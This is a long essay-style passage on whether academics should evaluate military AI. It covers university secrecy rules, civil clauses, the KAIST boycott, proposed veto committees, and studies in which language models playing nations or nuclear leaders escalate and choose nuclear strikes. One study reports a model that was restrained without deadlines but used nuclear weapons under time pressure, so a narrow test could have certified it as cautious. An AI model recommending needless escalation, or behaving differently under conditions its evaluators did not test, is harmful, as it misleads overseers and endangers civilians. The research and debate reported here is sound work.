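They also worry about what this involvement could do to universities. Secrecy could limit whom a laboratory hires and what it publishes, and staff could find that a reorganisation has moved them into defence work. The group proposes several protections:

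- Each institution should publicly declare how it will keep civilian AI research independent, and disclose its military funding and affiliations.
- It should commit to separating civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and funding.
- Students and early-career researchers should enter classified work only if they clearly opt in.
- Universities could consider review boards for the military implications of AI projects, similar to those for biosafety and research on people.

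They leave the details to each institution because they doubt one policy would suit all of them. For weapons testing, they suggest that researchers help write international standards while governments use their own personnel to validate the systems. This would keep most academics away from secret systems, but the group also hopes they will stress-test systems already in service, which is difficult to do from outside.

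Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue for separation partly because of physical danger. Under Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. They warn that nobody has settled how this applies to shared models, data and computing centres. They fear that universities, and even individual researchers, could become lawful targets if someone repurposes their work for weapons, and they want states to agree on clear definitions.

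The danger seems remote for a campus that only publishes tests. The Protocol also requires that an attack offer a definite military advantage, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A university computing centre that runs a targeting system during a war would be much more exposed. That exposure is a good reason to keep the infrastructure separate, even if the university has no moral objection to the work.

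AI Forge meets the condition of openness better than the condition of separation. Its projects must be fundamental research with openly licensed results. But NSF hopes the programme will create a more robust exchange of talent and ideas among universities, AI companies and government, so professors who insist on separate people and models would be working against one of its purposes.

### Universities that take defence money but refuse secrecy

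Many American universities adopted a version of the openness condition long before the current interest in AI. Stanford University's *Principles Concerning Research* says that scholars should be free to seek support from any source, which leaves room for the Defense Department. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), last revised in 2016, sets the limits. It bars secret research, with narrow exceptions, and counts a project as secret in any of three situations:

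- The university could not freely publish part of the documents that establish the project.
- There is good reason to expect a sponsor to restrict publication for more than 90 days, the time allowed for checking that a text does not reveal confidential information.
- Confidential data are so central that a team member without access could not take full part in the intellectually significant work.

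The university must also be free to disclose that a contract exists, who is paying, the general subject and the results. It does not accept secret theses for degrees. In promotion decisions, it disregards scholarly work that its full advisory board can't examine.

The policy has a narrow exception that lets one of several investigators use information under national security controls if it is peripheral to the project, so that colleagues without access are at no intellectual disadvantage. Suppose an intelligence agency offers a Stanford team secret reports for testing a model. If the reports are the test material, colleagues who can't read them can't write the questions or check the answers, and the policy would rule the project out. If the team instead builds its test from public documents, and one professor with a clearance confirms that they resemble the secret ones, the project could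 probably go ahead. The agency could then adapt the published test to its own reports.

MIT has moved secret work off campus instead of giving it up. Since the late 1960s, its policy has been to confine classified research to Lincoln Laboratory as far as possible, MIT News reported. The 2002 committee recommended allowing none on the main campus, arguing that an open campus was the best way for MIT to serve the public. MIT's *Working with Lincoln Laboratory* warns that only US citizens and other authorised people may do research at the laboratory, which can exclude students and postdoctoral researchers, and that publication may be restricted.

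The University System of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* similarly allows researchers to join projects that use classified information if they keep it off campus and leave any related campus work open. George Washington University's *Classified Research Policy* also links public service to an open intellectual environment. George Washington and MIT are both on GovSignals' list of AI Forge participants, so a commitment to openness has not kept them out of the programme.

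These rules all concern secrecy, and none of the provisions described here depends on the purpose of the research. Stanford's policy could allow an open project to make a targeting model more accurate, but not a secret test that might stop the army from buying a dangerous model. Someone who wants academic work to be both open and separate from weapons needs another rule, such as a civil clause.

### Would someone else do the work?

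Supporters sometimes add that one professor's refusal changes nothing, because someone else will do the work. This looks plausible for AI Forge, because far more institutions have joined the forum than it can probably fund. If one team withdrew, another would probably take its place.

The claim that refusal makes no difference because another team would do the work fits badly with the rest of the case for taking part. If the replacement team is just as good, a professor who accepts the work makes no difference either, and if it is worse, her refusal does have an effect. A supporter therefore can't call her participation valuable and her refusal irrelevant. And if many specialists refused together, agencies that are already short of expertise would have more trouble replacing them.

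A better version of the claim is that refusal affects the quality of the testing but not whether the military uses the model. This is consistent, but it assumes that poor testing will not delay use, and some of the strongest evidence against that assumption comes from people who favour the research. CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI, and DARPA hopes AI Forge will speed up adoption. If they are right, a lack of good research would hold some systems back, and academics who do that research would be helping to bring those systems into use.

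The effect of a researcher's refusal to take part depends on the system. An office that wants a model to summarise reports is unlikely to wait for her, so her refusal would mainly make the test worse. An AI agent that must pass certification before it handles secrets or controls equipment might have to wait. In that case, her research could supply what the military still needed to deploy it.

Supporters can reply that such delays may not last. CNAS sees growing pressure to give models more access and authority as they improve, and a commander at war may prefer an uncertified system to none. Refusal would then have gained some time but left the military without a good test when it most needed one. I think this is the best reply, and it is a strong reason for someone to develop the tests in advance, though a weaker one for any particular professor to do so under a military contract.

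## The case for refusing, and for letting institutions refuse

A researcher can refuse military work without believing that her refusal will stop anything. Supporters of taking part mostly compare outcomes, while people who refuse tend to ask what they would be responsible for if they took part. Some who refuse also think one person's refusal is too weak, and want universities to be able to refuse on behalf of everyone who works there.

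### Complicity in harm one cannot oversee

Some of the most prominent recent refusals came from people at AI companies. In April 2026, more than 580 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They argued that Google could not monitor what the military did with its models on classified networks, which have no outside connection, so the military's word would be the only safeguard against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes".

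Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, left after the company signed a deal that he says contained no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner (2026) writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he had sent the laboratory's chief executive a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight, but policy staff did not attend to it. He had earlier told Google's leaders that he had no problem with the company working for lawful administrations of either party. He objected to military work without enforceable limits.

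An academic evaluator may see even less than Google would, since an agency doesn't have to tell her which system her work helped or what that system did. Contributing alone can't make her complicit, because the agency's electricity supplier contributes too. The charge of complicity becomes serious when her help is specialised, a harmful use is foreseeable, and she can neither find out about that use nor withdraw her help. A classified evaluation of a targeting model could meet all of these conditions, whereas a published study of whether a chatbot gives consistent answers meets few of them.

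Supporters can reply that secrecy hides good as well as harm. The professor won't learn of the civilians who survive because her report kept a bad system out of service. They are right, so her ignorance doesn't settle the matter. But a person may reasonably want more assurance before doing work that might contribute to a killing than before turning down work that might prevent one.

Junior researchers often encounter this question in career advice. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), a group of early-career AI researchers recall fearing that working to improve AI would make them complicit, partly because of a paper that traced computer-vision research to surveillance. Established colleagues encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the technology, and some warned them against becoming "merely" the ethics person in their field. The group decided to keep ethics at the centre of their research,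 even if that meant less credibility. The advice they received resembles the argument that conscientious researchers should join military evaluations to improve the systems.

### Whether testing is part of building

In 1957, eighteen German physicists, including Max Born and Otto Hahn, declared that none of them would work on the production, testing or use of nuclear weapons. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi et al., 2025) presents the declaration as a model of scientific responsibility. The physicists had good reason to include testing, because a general can't rely on an untested bomb.

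Testing and development can be more closely connected with AI. A developer can repair the weaknesses that a test reveals and, if the marking is automatic, can also use the test to train the model by rewarding it for each point it gains. Some critics go further and say that the military has co-opted safety testing altogether.

Some people who want science to stay civilian still accept some military testing. Altmann and colleagues put arms control and the verification of disarmament "at a different level" from testing and developing material for weapons. On this view, the purpose of a test matters more than the activity. That seems right, but a test that an army commissions before deciding whether to buy falls between these two purposes and is hard to judge.

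### Open and international science

Researchers also have reason to refuse military work because it affects colleagues who never agreed to it. CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, has some 12,000 outside researchers from over 100 countries. It has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, Israel and Palestine, and Iran and the United States. John Ellis of King's College London, who wrote the section on CERN in the paper by Altmann and colleagues, thinks avoiding any association with military research played a key role in making this possible.

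Alexander Glazov of DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg, warns that military research would restrict access to the site and deter foreign investors. Russia paid about 27% of the construction costs of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser that DESY operates. FONAS, an association of German-speaking researchers on disarmament, says secrecy rules in dual-use projects could also exclude foreign researchers.

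The argument is convincing for restricted projects but much less so for open ones, because a foreign student can read and rerun an openly licensed test regardless of who paid for it. A rule limiting research to civilian work is also not enough to protect international cooperation. CERN had done no military work, but after the invasion of Ukraine it decided in 2023 not to renew its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes. Altmann and colleagues also oppose that decision, so readers who support it may not share their view of science as separate from politics.

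### MIT in 1969

In December 1968, 50 senior members of MIT's faculty began the best-known American protest against military research by signing a statement, now published as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968). They wrote that the Vietnam War had shaken their confidence in the government's ability to make wise and humane decisions. They asked colleagues and students to stop research on 4 March 1969 and spend the day discussing the misuse of science. They also hoped students would think about these issues before helping to build destructive weapons.

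A student group wanted everyone at MIT to abandon weapons research. According to Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power*, many professors backed away when newspapers reported the group's plans for a "research strike", because the protest seemed aimed at their employer as much as at the state. The two sides agreed to divide the work. The professors persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection, and students could attend it or strike.

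The larger dispute concerned the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT ran largely on defence money. In fiscal 1969 they accounted for almost 70% of the $176 million MIT spent on research, according to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*. Radical students thought a university should avoid research aimed at killing people. Moderates objected that secrecy violated free inquiry and that the laboratories drew talent away from problems such as housing and pollution.

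A 22-member panel recommended that MIT keep its laboratories and shift their work towards domestic and social problems. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that in October 1969 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, announced that the Instrumentation Laboratory would not renew its contract for Polaris and Poseidon missile guidance. He set up a standing committee to advise him on new contracts, but he was unsure that MIT could find the money to convert the laboratories. In 1970, MIT chose to keep Lincoln Laboratory and divest the Instrumentation Laboratory, which was renamed after its founder, Charles Stark Draper.

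The events of 4 March do not seem to explain the decision to divest on their own. The American Institute of Physics records that the panel's report contributed to it, and Bunk points out that the administration seriously considered divestment only after students tried to storm the building later that spring.

About a decade after MIT divested the laboratory, nuclear guidance systems still dominated its priorities and many scholars nearby kept their ties to it, according to Wiltshire in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*. The protesters largely succeeded if their purpose was to stop MIT from being answerable for missiles, but not if it was to have fewer missiles. MIT also gave up whatever influence an owner has over a laboratory's work.

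### The KAIST boycott

In 2018, AI researchers used refusal against someone else's university. The dispute over KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, took less than two months.

1. On 20 February, KAIST and the arms company Hanwha Systems opened a research centre for defence and AI. Its four main tasks were a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, aviation training and object tracking. C4Defence's *Artificial Intelligence Research Centre Set Up in Korea* reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part.
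2. In early March, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, began asking KAIST about the centre in private. He later said that he had sought assurances for more than a month, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*.
3. On 4 April, Walsh and more than 50 others from 30 countries published their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They would boycott every part of KAIST until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Until then they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.
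4. KAIST replied within hours. Shin denied any intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and promised no research "counter to human dignity", including weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh said that this left "some questions unanswered", according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears* (2018).
5. On 5 April, KAIST said that it would continue both its cooperation with Hanwha and its defence research, as reported by Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*.
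6. On 9 April, the 56 signatories ended the boycott, according to Conn (2018), in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*.

Shin's assurance left much uncovered. He described the centre's work as logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, and did not mention object tracking, which is probably the task closest to finding targets. The centre could have built a tracking system that left the final decision to a soldier without breaking his promise. The published assurances did not define meaningful human control, provide for outside inspection or limit what Hanwha could later do with the results.

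The boycotters had not asked KAIST for more. Walsh accepted that AI had legitimate military uses and called minefield clearance "a perfect job for a robot" (Times Higher Education, *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*, 2018). KAIST gave the boycotters roughly what they demanded and remained a defence partner. In 2020 it signed a new AI research agreement with Hanwha Systems (Lee, *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*). In 2023 the South Korean army moved a research centre with an AI and cyber division to the campus (KED Global, *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST*). In 2025 KAIST joined a defence AI partnership (Asia Economy, *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*).

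The boycott is good evidence that foreign colleagues can obtain a public promise quickly when private questions have failed. There is much less evidence that the promise changed any project. The tactic also depended on KAIST having announced the centre in a press release, so it can't be used against a classified evaluation that researchers abroad have never heard of.

### Civil clauses

Universities can also commit themselves to military work. In July 2026, Britain's defence ministry announced an alliance with 35 universities, which it hopes will "reorientate academia towards Defence and National Security". Demilitarise Education's *Defence Universities Alliance* urges universities to resist. A professor at one of the 35 can decline every defence contract and still work for a university allied with the ministry. A civil clause, by contrast, commits the whole institution to refusing military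 work.

Institutions word these restrictions differently, and small differences matter for evaluators. CERN's founding convention states that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". DESY's principles require research to pursue peaceful goals that serve civil society. Suppose an army asks a laboratory to assess whether the army should reject a targeting model. CERN's wording would seem to rule this out as work for a military requirement, even if the researchers hoped to keep the model out of use. A lawyer could at least argue that the work meets DESY's standard.

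Germany's first civil clause, a rule against military research, dates from 1946, when the occupying powers banned such research at the Technical University of Berlin, which had helped to develop the V-2 rocket. The university's senate reaffirmed the rule in 1991. Altmann and colleagues report that more than 70 German universities and research institutions now have civil clauses, and that many adopted them after long debates among researchers, students and staff. Only one university in Austria seems to have such a rule, and Italy and Sweden have none. The Science Council of Japan vowed in 1950 not to take part in research for war and reaffirmed its position in 1967 and 2017.

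Enforcement is uneven. CERN checks prospective partners, and Ellis recalls that it broke off talks with one institute over military lasers and with another over ballistic missiles. It works with some institutes that have military projects, but only where a fence separates the staff on those projects from the others. CERN still finds it hard to check that every outside scientist respects its rule. Some German clauses have the force of law, while others are voluntary declarations. A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences recommends that institutions set up ethics commissions on dual use, but these would only advise researchers and couldn't stop a project.

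The German government has moved away from strictly separating civilian and military research since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2024, the research ministry called for closer cooperation between the two, with funding to encourage it. That June, DESY's directors asked whether their restriction was still appropriate, and opponents responded with a petition. The 2025 coalition agreement promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research, and Bavaria had already banned civil clauses by law.

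The Flemish dispute has been about public money. From the 1990s, Flanders effectively barred government funding for military research at civilian institutions. In 2018 the minister responsible, Philippe Muyters, allowed such funding as long as the research did not support the development of offensive weapons, and the government later relaxed the rules further. Flemish universities still disagree about where the limits should be. Under the 2018 condition, an official would have to decide whether evaluating an offensive weapon supports its development.

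Defenders of civil clauses point to German scientists' contributions to two wars. They also appeal to fairness towards people who chose civilian work, such as the many physicists who joined DESY on the understanding that their research would have no military use. FONAS argues that without a clause each scientist must make the ethical decision alone, while grants and career incentives increasingly favour military topics. FONAS's argument is probably the best one for a common rule, since a doctoral student can cite the rule instead of having to explain her moral objections to her supervisor.

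Critics object that a civil clause also binds colleagues who want to do military research. Germany's constitution protects freedom of research, and the joint committee considers that a civil clause may violate that freedom, depending on its wording and on whether it is law or a voluntary declaration. Defenders reply that researchers are not free if lack of money forces them towards military sponsors. That is a good reason to fund civilian research, but it doesn't explain why a professor who sincerely wants to help defend Europe should be barred from doing so. Many clauses have democratic support because they were adopted after long debate, but a majority can't normally vote away an individual's constitutional right.

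The other objection concerns defence. The European Commission wants more support for dual-use technology, and its 2025 defence plan emphasises AI and cyber warfare. Glazov would put any additional military research in dedicated facilities away from cities. This would be fairly easy for AI evaluation, which needs computers and secure rooms, not a particle accelerator. Finding staff would be harder if most specialists worked at universities with civil clauses.

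The joint committee also considers civil clauses too narrow to deal with dual use, and a clause can't stop an army from downloading a published benchmark.

### An institutional veto

Some researchers want universities to be able to stop particular uses without banning all military work. The Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium does something like this. Since December 2024 it has reviewed international collaborations, and it reportedly stops those that have dual-use potential and involve partners in countries whose human rights records it considers problematic.

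Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose a more general veto on using or distributing research when there is a credible risk of weaponisation. They argue that ethics statements fail because nobody has to act on them. Their main precedent in universities is the review board for research on people, which can block a study before it starts but cannot control how others use the findings.

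The veto would apply at four points:

- when an institution receives money from a defence agency
- when it licenses research to another organisation
- when someone moves the research into actual use
- when researchers release code, models or data to a public repository

In the first case, an administrator would have ten days to write a memo on foreseeable military uses, and the veto body would then have to decide within 30 days. If it didn't, the project could go ahead.

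Defence funding would trigger a review but would not by itself justify a veto. Sahoo and colleagues list risks that could, including autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance of political opponents or ethnic minorities, and violations of international humanitarian law. Their sample rule for autonomous systems covers only research that applies directly to such weapons and has a defence connection, such as military funding. A military project on stopping an AI agent from leaking secrets would probably pass, while one on target recognition for a fully autonomous drone would probably fail.

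Their sample university committee has eight members with equal votes: three faculty researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. Any faculty member, committee member or outside community representative could start a case. A veto would need five votes. The committee would publish its reasons, researchers could appeal, and the committee would revisit every veto annually. The institution would pay the community representatives and provide them with independent legal advice.

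Sahoo and colleagues want the communities that military AI harms to lead the process and hold veto power directly, but their two representatives out of eight would need three more votes to block anything. They also say the veto should never cover publication, yet their sample grant condition requires a committee to review research before it is published. The conflict over publication should particularly concern evaluators, because tests often reach military users through publication.

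### What their toy model assumes

Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the argument with a small mathematical model. It begins with *n* actors, such as a researcher, a dean, a licensing office and a company, who share responsibility for what happens to a piece of research. Each has 1/*n* of it. Each of the other actors coordinates with probability α, so the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

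ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ / *n*

With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, this gives 0.95⁵/6, or about 0.13. Most of the reduction comes from dividing by six, since even perfect coordination would give only 0.17. That division is open to question, because two people who carry off a stolen safe are each responsible for the whole theft, not half of it.

The next part concerns competition. An institution chooses a level of restraint *r*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), while its competitors average *r̄*. Its payoff is

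*U* = β(1 − *r*)*r̄* + γ*r* − κ*r*²

The first term is the advantage of taking military work that competitors decline, the second is the prestige of appearing ethical, and the third is the cost of restraint. To find the institution's best choice, set the slope with respect to *r* to zero:

−β*r̄* + γ − 2κ*r* = 0

If all institutions are alike, *r* and *r̄* are equal, so *r* = γ/(2κ + β). With the default coefficients β = 0.8, γ = 0.3 and κ = 0.6, *r* = 0.3/(1.2 + 0.8) = 0.15. Institutions settle at this low level of restraint because each gains by taking what the others refuse.

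The share of harm prevented is then *D* × ρ × *r*, where *D* is the amount of ethics review, from 0 to 1. Even full review would prevent 1 × 0.13 × 0.15, or about 2%, of the harm.

Sahoo and colleagues represent a veto by setting ρ to 1, meaning full review, and *r* to the level of restraint the veto is supposed to enforce. If a user sets *r* to 0.8, the veto prevents 80% of the harm, so its success is an assumption the user enters. The model doesn't allow for the committee missing a dangerous project, splitting four to four or letting the 30 days run out, or for anyone getting a similar tool elsewhere.

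Suppose instead that the committee notices half of the dangerous transfers and blocks half of those, and a third of the blocked users find a substitute. Enforceability would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.17, barely better than the 0.13 without a veto. These numbers are also invented, but they show how much depends on the value that the model fixes at 1. The model illustrates why voluntary restraint might fail under competition, but it can't test whether a veto would do better. Sahoo and colleagues call for research on real veto decisions, which could test that.

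### Capture, vague triggers and lost defensive research

The people most interested in controlling a veto may be those who should not have it. Sahoo and colleagues accept that a government could use it to suppress research into official wrongdoing. They reply that the alternative is no governance and certain militarisation, but this overstates the choice, because universities already have secrecy rules and governments have export controls. Their proposed safeguards, appeals and published reasons, are more persuasive. But a university that wants defence money could still gain control of the committee less visibly, by appointing agreeable members and letting deadlines pass.

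Vague triggers would also cause trouble, as they did at MIT. Every member of the 1969 panel judged the Poseidon missile programme improper for a university laboratory, but Time reported that they split over vertical-takeoff aircraft. The majority defended the work because the aircraft could speed up travel between cities and were far from production. Noam Chomsky, a panel member, argued that their main use would be to repress insurgencies in countries under American influence. Much AI evaluation is more like the aircraft than the missile. Sahoo and colleagues' sample rule is reasonably precise, but elsewhere they offer "credible military integration" as a trigger, which could cover almost everything in AI Forge.

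The most serious objection is that a veto could stop research that would prevent harm. For example, a defence-funded study of whether an autonomous weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers would meet both conditions of the sample rule, because it applies directly to such weapons and has military funding. Some of the arms-control research that Fujimoto and Benz call for would need similar access to military systems. Sahoo and colleagues answer the general charge of slowing research by estimating a delay of 30 to 60 days, and they want institutions to protect peace-oriented research. Neither the estimate nor that protection would settle who tests the weapon after a veto.

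A committee could exempt tests whose results go to someone with the power to forbid the system, much as Altmann and colleagues treat disarmament work differently from weapons testing. But a defence ministry is often both the buyer and the body that could forbid the system. Before approving the contract, the committee could ask the ministry to commit in writing to what it will do if the system fails, and treat a refusal as important evidence in its decision.

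## Does evaluation restrain military use of AI or clear the way for it?

Much of the dispute over whether academics should take part depends on whether armed forces do in fact change, delay or stop an AI system's deployment when academics report a serious failure in it.

If evaluation restrains military use, there should be cases in which officials withdrew a system, postponed it or narrowed its permitted uses after a bad result. The best evidence would be a decision that cites the test. If evaluation clears the way, officials would cite good results as grounds for wider use, and bad results would lead to repairs and then approval. Tests may also make little difference, in which case deployment would keep to the same schedule whatever the researchers found.

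Repairs are hard to interpret because a repaired system may be safer but also used far more. That outcome would satisfy someone who worries about errors but not someone who objects to the system's purpose. Agencies can also act on a finding in secret, so a limited public record doesn't prove that they ignored it.

### Language models in simulated wars

The best-known academic tests put language models in charge of simulated countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model play eight invented nations for fourteen simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, running each model ten times in each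 of three starting situations, for a total of 150 games.

They gave each action a severity *x*, from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear attack, and scored it as

score = 2ˣ − 4

De-escalation scores −2 and a nuclear attack scores 60. A nation's scores for each day are added together, so opening peace talks and launching a nuclear attack on the same day would score 58.

All five models escalated at first, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation during the games. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 even in games that began without a conflict. Among the models with safety training, nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2% of actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose nuclear attacks in about 7% of its actions.

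Rivera and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. They gave the nations conflicting goals even in the neutral scenario, and accept that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive. They also had no human players for comparison.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame. The 214 national security experts formed 48 teams and responded to an invented crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. Three OpenAI models simulated such teams in separate games, with 80 games for each version of the set-up. Of the 21 possible actions over two moves, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less.

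The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. The models also followed their briefings badly, which might worry a commander more. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did. When the researchers added the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often.

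### Nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intended action. It then chose its real action, which could differ from the announcement, without seeing the opponent's choice.

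At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions or surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The most useful result for evaluators is that GPT-5.2 became more aggressive when games had a deadline. Without one, it showed restraint and lost every match against the other models. With one, it always used at least tactical nuclear weapons, and it won 75% of its matches. An evaluator who tested it only without deadlines could have certified it as cautious. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other details in those scenarios.

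The game also had an accident rule, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent a miscommunication or technical failure. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of this rule. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals count the accidents as the models' own behaviour. The objection is fair. Payne explains the accidents in his text, but his totals make GPT-5.2 look twice as likely as Gemini to start an all-out nuclear war, when only Gemini chose to start one. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, so they may have inflated other totals too.

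The set-up probably encouraged aggression as well. In some scenarios a leader was told that the opportunity "may not come again", and the rules rewarded territorial gains. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that calling games played entirely by AI "wargames" is a category error, because wargames exist to study how people think under strategic pressure. It accepts that such games can still help researchers understand how models behave.

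Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, replaced the long game with many short questions. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and every model chose actual use in less than 2%. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An evaluator who asked each question once would therefore have learned little. But consistency alone isn't reassuring, since Gemini was the most consistent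 model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

The models' advice also varied by country. They chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because some of the difference may reflect real nuclear doctrines. The language of the prompt can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that prompting in Japanese greatly reduced recommendations to strike for some models.

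The benchmark has no human answers, and its multiple-choice format leaves out much of what an adviser might say. When the researchers let models reject all the listed options in a sample of escalation questions, the models did so 19% of the time. None of these studies shows what a real official would do after reading a model's advice, or explains the models' behaviour. League and Dawson (2026) ran another game between two nuclear-armed nations and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of the escalation is still unknown.

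### What happened after the warnings

No defence body appears to have said publicly that it changed a decision because of any of these studies. The most important limit on AI in this area, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, is older than all of them, so they can't have prompted it. The United States committed itself to that limit in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made some such commitment.

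OpenAI and Meta loosened their restrictions on military use in 2024. Rivera and colleagues noted in January that both companies prohibited military applications. OpenAI dropped its explicit ban that month, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies in November.

It is also hard to identify a decision that the studies could have changed. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs reports Tong Zhao of Princeton University as saying that major powers already use AI in wargames, but that how far they use it in real military decisions is uncertain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not comment on Payne's results.

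Elbaum and Panter (2025) responded to the 2024 warnings by using the same experiment to argue for adoption. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, they reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral 7B. Instructing it to consider de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were "premature", partly because they considered adoption inevitable.

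The finding is useful because anyone can add a sentence to a prompt, but it only weakly supports that conclusion. The games still escalated, and the researchers did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their objectives. The model took roughly six nuclear actions across ten games with the original prompt and none with the de-escalation prompt. Ten games without a nuclear action are too few to rule out a serious risk, because a tester could be 95% confident only that such actions occur in fewer than about 26% of games.

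Critics of academic participation fear this pattern, in which researchers report a failure, others find a partial repair, and the repair becomes a reason to go ahead. However, Elbaum and Panter were writing for a policy debate, and there is no sign that an agency approved a system because of their paper.

### Testing without an agreed threshold

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West think the problem lies in current AI testing methods as well as in how officials use the results. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

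Traditionally, a society first decides how much harm it will tolerate from a dangerous technology, and regulators turn that into a threshold. Engineers then gather evidence that a particular system, in a particular use, meets it. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers also grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. At the lowest grade, a system may fail up to 10% of the time, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%.

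Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations first test what a model can do in general, or whether it follows its makers' intentions, and then decide for themselves whether the result is acceptable. They call it revisionism when these groups describe such work in established engineering terms, such as "safety case" (an assurance case for safety). They fear that officials responsible for military risk will assume a system has met the standards those terms usually imply. An aviation authority approves a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, whereas a model's score on general puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can identify a target.

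Their American example is Task Force Lima, which the Defense Department set up in 2023 to work out how to evaluate and use generative AI. It ended with the creation of the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also cite the Israeli army's use of language models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, which helped to identify targets. Published research had already found that such models perform poorly in Arabic. This suggests that publishing a finding may not prevent use, although it doesn't show whether the commanders knew about the research.

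The argument for a threshold is convincing. The limit for the weakest of those engineering grades is 10%, and Elbaum and Panter's ten clean games would not show that nuclear actions occur in fewer than 10% of games. Showing that would take about thirty. The comparison is loose, because the grades apply to protective functions such as an emergency shutdown. Still, setting a threshold would require someone to say how often a military adviser may recommend a nuclear strike without good reason, and the crisis studies leave that question open.

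It is less clear that AI safety testing has displaced something stricter. FAS says the department has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, particularly for open-ended uses. The older methods may never have covered language models properly. DARPA's request for assurance cases in AI Forge is also fairly close to what Khlaaf and Myers West want, as long as someone other than the developers and evaluators sets the threshold.

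Khlaaf has specifically asked for independent assessment. In summer 2025, the department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Its AI office did not say whether it had vetted the companies' models beforehand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Khlaaf told the outlet that the military had always required an independent check of suppliers' claims, and that the models would probably fall short of normal defence thresholds.

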